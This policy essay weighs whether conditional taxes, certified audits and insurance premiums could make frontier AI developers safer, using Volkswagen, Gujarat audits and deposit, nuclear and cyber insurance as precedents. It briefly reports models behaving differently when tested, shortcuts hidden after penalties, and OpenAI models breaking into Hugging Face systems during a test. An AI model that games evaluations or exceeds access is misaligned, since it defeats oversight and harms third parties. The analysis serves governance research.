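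The size of the levy seems to matter less than one might expect. The Swedish tax was tiny, but companies still found large savings once they had to look for them. A small levy can work this way only when the precautions pay for themselves. The soft drinks levy was large enough to persuade many producers, but not Coca-Cola, to risk changing the taste of their products.

### Why AI is a harder case

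Martin and colleagues had data on almost 7,000 factories, whereas an AI levy would apply to perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, too few for that kind of comparison. One advantage of the small number is that a developer responsible for a sixth of the industry's performance has more reason to care about a shared target than a Norwegian ferry company, which barely affects the national total.

A shared target would still be dangerous for AI. A kilogram of NOx does similar damage whichever ship emits it, so one owner's larger cuts can reasonably make up for another's smaller ones. One AI developer's low risk of catastrophe does not offset another's high risk in the same way. Suppose the target is an average accident risk of 1% a year. Five developers with a risk of 0.1% each and a sixth with a risk of 5% would meet it, yet the chance that at least one of them has an accident would be about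 5.5%, nearly all of it from the sixth. Each developer, and probably each powerful model, would therefore need to meet the condition separately.

Harm from AI has no agreed unit, whereas sugar can be measured in grams and electricity use in kilowatt-hours. The certifier would have to use tests as a substitute, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. This makes an AI levy more likely to rely on certificates of good management, and the evidence that these reduce harm is weaker.

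Success would also be hard to recognise, because the worst losses would be rare. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and a levy would halve it. Over ten years, the chance of no accident at all is about 55% without the levy and 74% with it. Within a year of collecting the soft drinks levy, the British government could see that the levy had changed recipes. If it had not, the government could have raised the rate or tightened the threshold. A government with an AI levy would have to base those adjustments mostly on test results and smaller incidents.

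## Whether a safety test can decide a tax bill

As of the end of 2026, AI safety tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it is safe. A large levy that depended on a test score would also give developers a reason to make the tests less informative, as carmakers did with emissions tests. A safer levy would depend on whether a developer had let outside examiners check its work against a public standard.

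### Four kinds of condition

| Condition | AI version | Who could check it | How a company could meet it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on safety | At least 10% of research spending goes to safety | Tax auditors with technical advisers | Relabel ordinary development as safety work |
| A certified process | The company has a safety framework and follows it | Accredited auditors or a regulator | Write a framework that demands little |
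| A test result | The newest model passes a set of safety tests | Government or independent testers | Train the model for the test, or submit a different version |
| No serious incidents | The company has nothing reportable in a year | A regulator that collects incident reports | Hide incidents, or be lucky |

Spending is the easiest condition for a tax authority to verify, since it already checks what companies say they spent. But the same work can make a model both safer and more profitable. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A company could have claimed the entire cost of that work as safety research.

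Records of computing power would help a little. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI rules, would have developers report how far they have automated their own research. These reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as shares of computing power, with the developers' own estimates only as a supplement. A spending condition could rely on similar figures, but an auditor could not tell from a computer log whether a job reduced any risk, only which team ran it.

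For a certified process, the main question is who writes the standard. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). ARI objects that such state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. Suppose one developer promises to have three outside laboratories test every model, and another promises to consider appropriate testing. The second promise is much easier to keep, so a levy waived solely for keeping promises would favour the vaguer one.

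ARI therefore separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. A levy would need both, because a developer judged only on compliance could lower its bill by weakening its framework. OpenAI, for example, said in the 2025 revision of its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

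An absence of incidents depends too much on luck to be a good test of safety. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The careless developer would qualify for the waiver in 99% of years and the careful one in 99.5%. Because those rates differ by only half a percentage point, a $200 million levy would reward care with an average of $1 million a year.

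Minor incidents are more common and so more informative, but the company itself usually finds them first. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and so would pay more tax. If an engineer discovers a borderline case in the last week of the tax year, calling it an ordinary software fault could save the company $200 million.

### Relabelled research in China

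The best estimate of how much companies fake their spending to meet a condition comes from a Chinese tax cut. From 2008, companies that qualified as high-tech paid 15% tax on profits instead of 25%. To qualify, large companies had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research, medium-sized ones 4% and small ones 6%.

A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.9 million would fall just short of the research threshold and owe 2.5 million yuan in tax. Reporting another 100,000 yuan of research would cut its tax to about 1.5 million. It could do that by hiring another engineer or by moving part of an office manager's salary into the research accounts.

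Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied company tax records and found a significant increase in reported research. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of reported research spending. The precise figure depends on the assumptions of the economic model they fitted to the tax records, since they did not inspect each company's accounts. In an earlier summary, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) identified administrative costs as a source of the relabelling.

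The result is moderately encouraging for a spending condition, because most of the reported research was real. If AI developers behaved the same way, a rule requiring $100 million of safety research would produce about $76 million of real research. The researchers also estimated that doubling real research would raise a company's productivity by 9%.

The share could be higher in AI, because safety research is harder to tell apart from other AI research than office costs are from research. It could also be lower, because China's tax offices had thousands of companies to check, while an AI levy would apply to about half a dozen, so auditors could examine each one closely. It is also unclear how much safety the genuine $76 million would buy.

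### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Car emissions tests are a closer parallel to AI safety tests. For many years, European regulators measured a car's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed driving cycle of about 20 minutes. Several governments set car taxes based on the results.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official fuel figures with records from more than a million cars on the road. Cars that were new in 2001 used about 8% more fuel than their official figures, and those new in 2015 used about 40% more. Much of this gap was legal, because carmakers could choose tyres with low resistance, test at a favourable temperature and tune the engine for the known test cycle.

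A 2021 study of Dutch drivers' fuel records by the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found that gaming of fuel ratings increased sharply after governments tightened emissions policies, which suggests that the incentives caused much of it. The study also found that buyers gained on balance, because gaming was cheaper than real improvement and kept car prices down, but the extra emissions harmed people who had no part in those sales. An AI developer's customers might likewise accept an easy safety test if it gave them cheaper models.

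Volkswagen went further and broke the law. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving two diesel Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

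The Volkswagens contained software that recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Some American buyers had received a $1,300 tax credit for choosing a clean diesel. The *Los Angeles Times* put the total cost of the credits at $51 million.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Penalties on that scale evidently did not deter managers who expected no one to check the cars on the road.

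Europe has since added road tests to its approval process. For AI, the equivalent would be unannounced tests of the model customers actually use, as well as tests of the version the developer submits. But the university researchers could get the cars like anyone else, whereas outsiders cannot access models that a developer uses only internally.

### Sharp thresholds and sliding scales

When a small change in a measurement makes a large difference to a bill, results tend to cluster just on the cheaper side of the threshold, which economists call bunching. British soft drinks with 4.9 grams of sugar are one example, and American cars are another. A new car rated below 22.5 miles per gallon owes a "gas guzzler" tax of at least $1,000, while one rated at 22.5 owes nothing. James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found in 2012 that carmakers adjusted their vehicles' ratings to fall just above such thresholds.

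Companies that bunch just below a tax threshold aren't always cheating. A drink cut to 4.9 grams of sugar to avoid a tax that starts at 5 grams does contain less sugar. But a threshold makes the last small step extremely valuable, whether the company takes it honestly or not. Suppose an AI developer must score 80 out of 100 on a safety test to avoid a $200 million levy. A developer scoring 79 would save $200 million by gaining one point, while a developer scoring 60 would save nothing by gaining ten. Points above 80 would save nothing either.

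With a sliding scale, the levy could fall by $5 million for each point between 60 and 100. The developer with 79 points would owe $105 million and could save $5 million by gaining another point, as could a developer with 60 points or 90. If luck moved a score by two points, the bill would change by $10 million instead of possibly $200 million. The examiner would also face less pressure over any single judgement.

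A sliding scale does not make honest work more attractive than gaming. If real safety work costs $3 million a point and coaching the model for the test costs $1 million, a developer that cares only about profit will choose coaching under either system. The scale also requires a test that can distinguish 70 from 75 as reliably as 79 from 80. Some dangers have a threshold, such as the point at which a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and a sliding scale could reward a developer for small improvements that leave its model past that point.

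In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold was more cost-effective than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. This is probably because a credit pays for every relabelled yuan, while a threshold pays nothing to companies that cannot reach it and nothing extra to those already past it. The better design therefore depends on how companies game the rules. Sliding scales suit noisy measurements, but they can reward every company for cheating a little.

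One compromise would be to set a minimum safety standard and lower the levy the further a model exceeds it. The government would block any model that fell below the minimum, so a developer couldn't simply pay the levy and release it.

### What AI safety tests can certify at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. They usually publish a system card with each new model, a report that includes safety test results. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known types. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new types. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would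 detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Anthropic made those judgements about its own models. A 2% levy on its revenue, at the 2026 rate of about $68 billion a year, would come to almost $1.4 billion. If the levy had depended on the higher threshold, Anthropic would have had that sum at stake in every close judgement about Mythos 5.2.

Reaching a threshold also doesn't mean a model is unsafe to release. Under frameworks of this kind, a company can add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. A levy on every model that reached the threshold would tax capability, however good the safeguards were, and would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

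Tests show what a model can do more reliably than what it can't. A model that completes a dangerous task under supervision has the ability, but if it fails, someone with better tools or more time might still get it to succeed. A certificate that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore shows only that a particular group of testers did not find it.

Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all fail. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.1%. If criminals made a million similar attempts, as many as 1,000 could still succeed. The calculation assumes that criminals are no more inventive than the testers.

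By the same rule, no test can directly certify a low chance of catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk was below 0.1%, a regulator would need about 3,000 accident-free years of operation. Six developers would take 500 years to accumulate that many, even if their models never changed.

It is harder still to test how a model will behave when nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that some models' outputs mention that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Google reported that month that penalising a model's visible shortcuts can hide them instead of stopping them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model could behave differently under testing without anyone intending it.

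Requiring several tests makes it more likely that a careful developer will fail one by mistake. ARI's plan covers five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the model. If a careful developer has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing all five. If any failure triggers a $200 million levy, the developer should expect to pay about $45 million on average because of test errors. Five smaller levies, one for each area, would make a single error less expensive.

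An examiner can already certify some narrower claims, such as that a model completed a listed dangerous task, that its safeguards withstood a stated amount of attack before a given date, or that the developer ran the tests it had promised. These claims are useful to a regulator, but none of them shows that the model is safe.

### Who would certify

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is a tax bill, but any of them could provide a body to certify which developers qualify for the waiver. Enacting one first could also help a levy pass the Senate, whose rules for tax bills favour conditions based on existing standards.

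| Plan | Who would examine the models | What developers would have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
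| ARI's plan | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Minimum federal standards that can rise but not fall |

The SAFE AI Act would suit a levy best, because it would provide both a public standard and examiners whom the developers don't choose. Its sponsors also plan mandatory incident reports and civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a levy that relied on them would have to wait too.

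Under the MONITOR Act, a levy would have little effect on new releases, since a model without approval could not go on sale. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would provide examiners but no binding standard, so the levy law would have to specify what counts as passing. An earlier draft might offer a starting point, since it defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

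Supporters of private verifiers argue that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could keep up. ARI replies that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, so the government should do all the examining at first. Once enough accredited private examiners exist for a given risk, each developer would face both a government examination and one by a private firm of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one private examiner and the government would assign another. The government would always do some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate.

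Institute for Security and Technology (2026) supports part of this argument. It points out that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It also warns that a proposed requirement for approval before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under a levy, if developers had to pay until they were certified, a staff shortage would cost them money through no fault of their own. If they owed nothing while they waited, they would have a reason to delay the examiners.

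Government examiners may not be impartial either. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A levy couldn't work that way, because developers can't aim for an unpublished standard. Officials might also favour a national champion, or fail companies to raise revenue when the budget is short. A right of appeal would help, as would a rule that keeps the levy's proceeds out of the examiners' budget.

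### When the company pays the certifier

The clearest evidence on this conflict of interest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits from private auditors, whom they chose and paid. The auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although the true readings were typically higher.

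The researchers studied 473 plants and changed the system for a randomly chosen group. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

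A rule against paying for a favourable result would not be enough. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The plants in Gujarat didn't need to pay for individual results, because an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers. If an AI evaluator earned $5 million a year from a developer and its report decided whether the developer owed a $200 million levy, both would know that an unfavourable report might lose the evaluator next year's contract. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft more broadly as a victory for the company's business interests.

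The voluntary audits that six companies have promised the White House show a further weakness. By Stan's account, the deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum internal standards on safety controls. The companies can therefore choose their auditors before they write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits.

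ARI's plan contains safeguards similar to those in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the private examiners. Examiners would rotate, face limits on taking jobs at companies they had examined, and get extra scrutiny if their findings differed markedly from others' findings. An examining firm could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. This limit would be hard to apply with so few developers. If it were 20%, a firm with no other business would need at least five frontier clients, which is almost the whole industry. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

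Safety tests need good records as well as independent examiners. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argued in August that the FRONTIER Act needed records made as events happened and truly independent verification. Tax auditors also depend on such records. A developer that had to log each test when it began could not run ten tests and show the examiner only the best one.

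### Which conditions could carry a large payment

The largest payment could depend on a certified process, provided that the government sets the standard and pays or assigns the examiners. A developer controls whether it gives the examiners access, runs the required tests and fixes the faults they find. These are largely matters of fact, so a court could review the decision without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But good procedures do not guarantee a safe model, just as Germany's energy certificates did not show how much energy a factory saved. The required procedures would therefore need to include demanding tests, even though the tax bill would not depend on the scores.

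The next possible test is how much a developer spends on safety. The Chinese evidence suggests that much of the reported spending would be genuine, and a mistake would waste money but would not certify a dangerous model as safe. The tax waived should be close to the spending required, however. A developer that could avoid a $1 billion levy by spending $100 million on safety research would have a strong reason to relabel $100 million of other spending as safety research.

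If safety tests were reliable, their results should count most in setting the bill, because they come closest to measuring the danger itself. For now, they should affect only a small part of the bill, preferably on a sliding scale and for narrow questions such as how well safeguards resist attack. Tying a large sum to test results could also make the tests less useful for other purposes. Regulators need trustworthy tests to decide whether to block a model, and developers need them to find their own mistakes, but both would have less reason to trust a good score if it were worth $1 billion.

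An absence of incidents is the worst basis for a large payment, because it mostly rewards luck and would discourage developers from reporting the small failures that warn of larger ones. ARI would never penalise a developer merely for truthfully disclosing how it automates its research, and it makes sense to treat incident reports the same way. Charging developers for failing to report incidents would improve safety more than charging them for having incidents.

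## Insurance premiums that depend on safety

Insurance has made some industries safer, mainly where inspectors could examine the customer's business closely and the customer had a lot to lose. Cyber insurers could see little of their customers' businesses, and their premiums improved security much less. AI insurers are in a similar position in 2026. The cover they sell is also so small compared with the damage from a catastrophe that even a perfectly calculated premium would give a developer little reason to prevent one.

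### How a premium can work like a levy

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to carry $1 billion of liability insurance. An insurer quotes $50 million a year to a developer that does no outside testing and $20 million to one that does. The $30 million difference works like a conditional levy, with the insurer as certifier, and a developer that can arrange the testing for $10 million will do it. An insurer has more reason than a tax official to judge safety carefully, because it may have to pay if it gives the discount to a careless developer, while the official loses nothing by wrongly granting a waiver.

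The insurer needs data on past losses to know how much testing reduces the risk, and it must be able to inspect the developer to check that the testing happened. A developer also has little reason to buy cover or worry about its price if it doesn't expect to bear the loss itself, either because courts never hold it liable or because it has few assets to lose. A law can force it to buy cover, but the premium will still be low if the insurer never expects to pay a claim.

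| Insurance | Who sets the premium | What lowers it | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank deposits | A federal agency | More capital, fewer bad loans, better examination ratings | Government examiners |
| US nuclear power | A pool of private insurers and an industry-owned mutual | Better plant ratings | Insurers, peer inspectors and the federal regulator |
| US workplace injuries | Private insurers and state funds | Fewer and cheaper past claims | Insurers' safety staff and government inspectors |
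| Cyberattacks | Private insurers | Smaller size and, increasingly, specific security measures | Often nobody, since many insurers rely on questionnaires |

### Bank deposits

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays American depositors when a bank fails. Until 1993 it charged every bank the same rate, so a reckless lender paid no more than a cautious one of the same size. It then sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and their examiners' ratings, and charged them between 23 and 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits.

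The formula that the FDIC adopted in 2016 for most small banks makes finer distinctions. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

rate = constant − 1.26L − 0.72E + 0.94N + 1.52C

The rate is in cents per $100 of the bank's assets minus its equity. L is the bank's capital and E is its pre-tax profit, both as percentages of assets. N is the percentage of assets in loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, and C is the examiners' average rating, from 1 for the best banks to 5 for the worst. The FDIC took the weights from a statistical analysis of which banks had failed within three years. It also applies a minimum and a maximum rate.

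If a bank with $1 billion in assets raises another $10 million in capital, L rises by about one point and the bank's premium falls by about $126,000 a year. If capital costs the bank five percentage points more than deposits do, using $10 million of capital instead of deposits costs it an extra $500,000 a year. The lower premium covers only about a quarter of that, so it would rarely change the bank's decision by itself.

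For about ten years, most banks had even less incentive than this. In 1996 the insurance fund exceeded its legal target of $1.25 per $100 of insured deposits. The law then barred the FDIC from charging banks in the best group as long as the fund stayed at the target. In most years until 2006, more than 90% of banks paid nothing. This was in effect a conditional levy with an easy condition. Banks had a reason to stay in the best group, but no financial reason to become safer within it. A new bank could also grow quickly without paying into the fund.

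Congress changed the law to let the FDIC charge nearly all banks again from 2007, but the financial crisis arrived before the fund had grown much. The fund fell from $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a deficit of $21 billion at the end of 2009, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance. A safety levy for AI could fail in the same way if it stopped once a compensation fund looked full.

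Some evidence suggests that risk-based premiums reduce risk-taking. Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven compared banks in 56 countries in the 1990s and found that deposit insurance encouraged risk-taking less where premiums depended on risk, or where depositors or banks shared the losses. Countries with such rules may also have had better bank supervisors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the premium.

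The FDIC has two advantages that an AI insurer would lack. It has records of thousands of bank failures, and its examiners can demand to see a bank's loans.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident and funds those payments in two layers. Each operator first buys private insurance, which has covered $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

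The shared payment does not depend on safety, so the owner of the best-run reactor would owe the same $166 million as the owner of the worst. Operators have never had to make this payment, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the private insurance layer covered about $71 million in claims and legal costs. In the essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues that capping liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to reduce catastrophic risk.

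American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private layer, sends its own engineers to the plants and adjusts premiums partly according to their safety ratings. But in the early 2020s the average premium for a site with one reactor was only about $1.3 million a year. A large reactor that stops for a day loses about 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth almost $1 million at $40 each, so avoiding a two-day shutdown is worth more than a full year's premium.

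An operator could also lose its plant in an accident. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. NEIL, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Members pay for one another's accidents through NEIL, so each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO does not publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a manager whose plant is rated poorly faces embarrassment before colleagues. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

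Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience, so the fall doesn't show how much difference the insurers or inspectors made.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of pressure from peers. According to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO's inspectors criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO had far more influence once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

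### Workplace injuries

American employers must usually insure their workers against injury on the job. For larger employers, the premium depends on past claims, a practice known as experience rating. A builder with a $10 million payroll, in a trade where insurance costs $5 per $100 of pay, starts with a premium of $500,000. An insurer might multiply that by 0.8 after a few good years or by 1.2 after bad ones, so the builder would pay $200,000 less with a good record than with a bad one.

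The builder can earn the discount by preventing accidents, for example with better scaffolding, but it can also earn it by contesting claims, pressing injured workers to return early or discouraging them from reporting injuries at all. A fall in claims is therefore weak evidence of greater safety.

Deaths are better evidence, because an employer can hardly hide them. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared American states and industries with different levels of compensation, and estimated that workplace deaths would be roughly a fifth to a third higher without the insurance system. Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins found that death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries fell significantly after the province introduced experience rating in 1984. These studies suggest a real effect on safety, though each relies on a statistical model to separate that effect from other changes.

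Employers seem to respond to experience rating both by doing more for safety and by managing claims more aggressively. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found both responses when they surveyed firms in Quebec in the 1990s.

A company's own records can leave out most of its injuries. Tahira Probst and two colleagues studied 38 contractors on one American construction site, where a single insurance programme recorded everyone's medical claims. The claims included about 10.9 reportable injuries per 100 workers, while the contractors' official logs listed 3.1. Contractors with a poor safety culture left out 81% of the injuries they should have reported, and the others left out 47%. The study did not test whether premiums caused the underreporting.

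The evidence for inspections is more direct. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection. Over the following years, these workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar uninspected ones, with no detectable loss of jobs. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues also found stronger evidence for fines following inspections than for experience rating.

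Experience rating would work poorly for AI developers in any case, for the same reasons that an absence of incidents is a poor condition for waiving a levy.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, since it also covers software and threats that change every year. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, and many people hoped insurers would reward good security as they reward warehouse sprinklers.

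In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined more than 235 American cyber insurance policies. The insurers asked about security, but many based their prices mainly on a customer's size and industry, and some charged a flat rate. A hospital that spent heavily on protecting its network could therefore pay almost as much as a careless one of the same size.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the harsher conclusion Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached in 2025, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced their security requirements. Allen accepts most of this and blames missing information, saying that insurers had no reliable way to check customers' security and never systematically pooled their data on attacks.

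Insurance that covers ransoms can also make attacks more profitable. In a study of 453 ransomware attacks in the Netherlands, Tom Meurs and colleagues found that, among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without. Insured companies may differ in other ways, however, and in 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay.

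Cyber insurers became stricter only after a wave of expensive ransomware claims caused them to lose money. In the last quarter of 2021, American cyber insurance prices were about 130% higher than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers then refused to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These refusals, rather than finely adjusted prices, probably led more companies to adopt it. Waiting for losses before becoming stricter would be far too dangerous for catastrophic AI risks.

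### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove cover. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most affected businesses have not checked their policies.

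A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, helps explain the retreat. It judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. One problem is the maximum loss, since a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once. Developers and users also know much more about their systems than insurers do. The size of a typical claim is unclear too. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars over an airline's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

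A small specialist market does tie cover to performance. The insurer Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. It can examine the system before setting a price, much as a nuclear insurer visits a plant. Other specialists cover hallucinations and lawsuits, but their highest limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Frontier developers buy insurance, but apparently far too little to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of its copyright settlement. In its prospectus, the company doubts that the insurance industry has the capacity to cover a catastrophe and says that insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO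 Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside for a year of large losses, but unless it passes some of the risk to outside reinsurers, no independent party has a reason to inspect the developer or charge it more for carelessness.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some claims over intellectual property. This limit can't bind people outside the contract, but they may also struggle to recover their losses. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two companies had no contract covering the break-in. Hugging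 Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law whom Allen cites, think the retreat is temporary. They expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber market did, and they point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may well be right about ordinary losses. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature commercially, and even then it did little to improve security.

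### Why a small policy means a small incentive

An insurer with a $300 million limit has no reason to charge for damage beyond it. For the developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, the insurer expects to pay $300,000 a year. If the developer halves the risk, it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only $150,000. Even if the premium were seven times the expected payout, the developer would save only about $1 million a year by halving the risk.

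Raising the cover to $20 billion would still leave the premium far too low, even if the insurer measured the risk perfectly. Halving the risk would save the insurer $10 million a year, or 2% of the harm prevented.

Insurers could still improve safety through inspection. A requirement to log what AI agents do, or to restrict their internet access during tests, might prevent both small and large accidents, and an insurer might insist on it just to avoid the small ones. The insurer would have much less reason to ask for a precaution that helps only against a catastrophe, such as delaying a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

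### Shared liability among developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making developers insure one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in its models and its AI revenue.

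Suppose there are six developers, each with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the $1 trillion accident. Today each has an expected loss of $100 million a year from its own accidents. Shared liability would add about $500 million a year from its rivals' accidents, because a single accident would bankrupt all six. The money available to victims would rise from $100 billion to $600 billion. A developer's own accident would still cost it no more than $100 billion, so most of the new incentive would be to watch its competitors.

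Friedman hopes that developers would then share safety tools, agree on common practices and audit one another. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily did a little of this in 2025, when they tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. Shared liability would make such work more valuable to developers. A developer that could halve a rival's risk by inspecting it would save an expected $50 million a year.

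But the other four developers would each save $50 million from the same inspection without paying for it, so all five might wait for someone else to act. They could solve this by jointly funding inspectors, as the nuclear operators did. But most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so an engineer visiting from another state was unlikely to work for a competitor. An AI developer that opened its unreleased models to a competitor might lose its lead, and the competitor could exaggerate a danger to delay a launch. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law to permit cooperation, but developers could also use it to agree on standards that keep new companies out.

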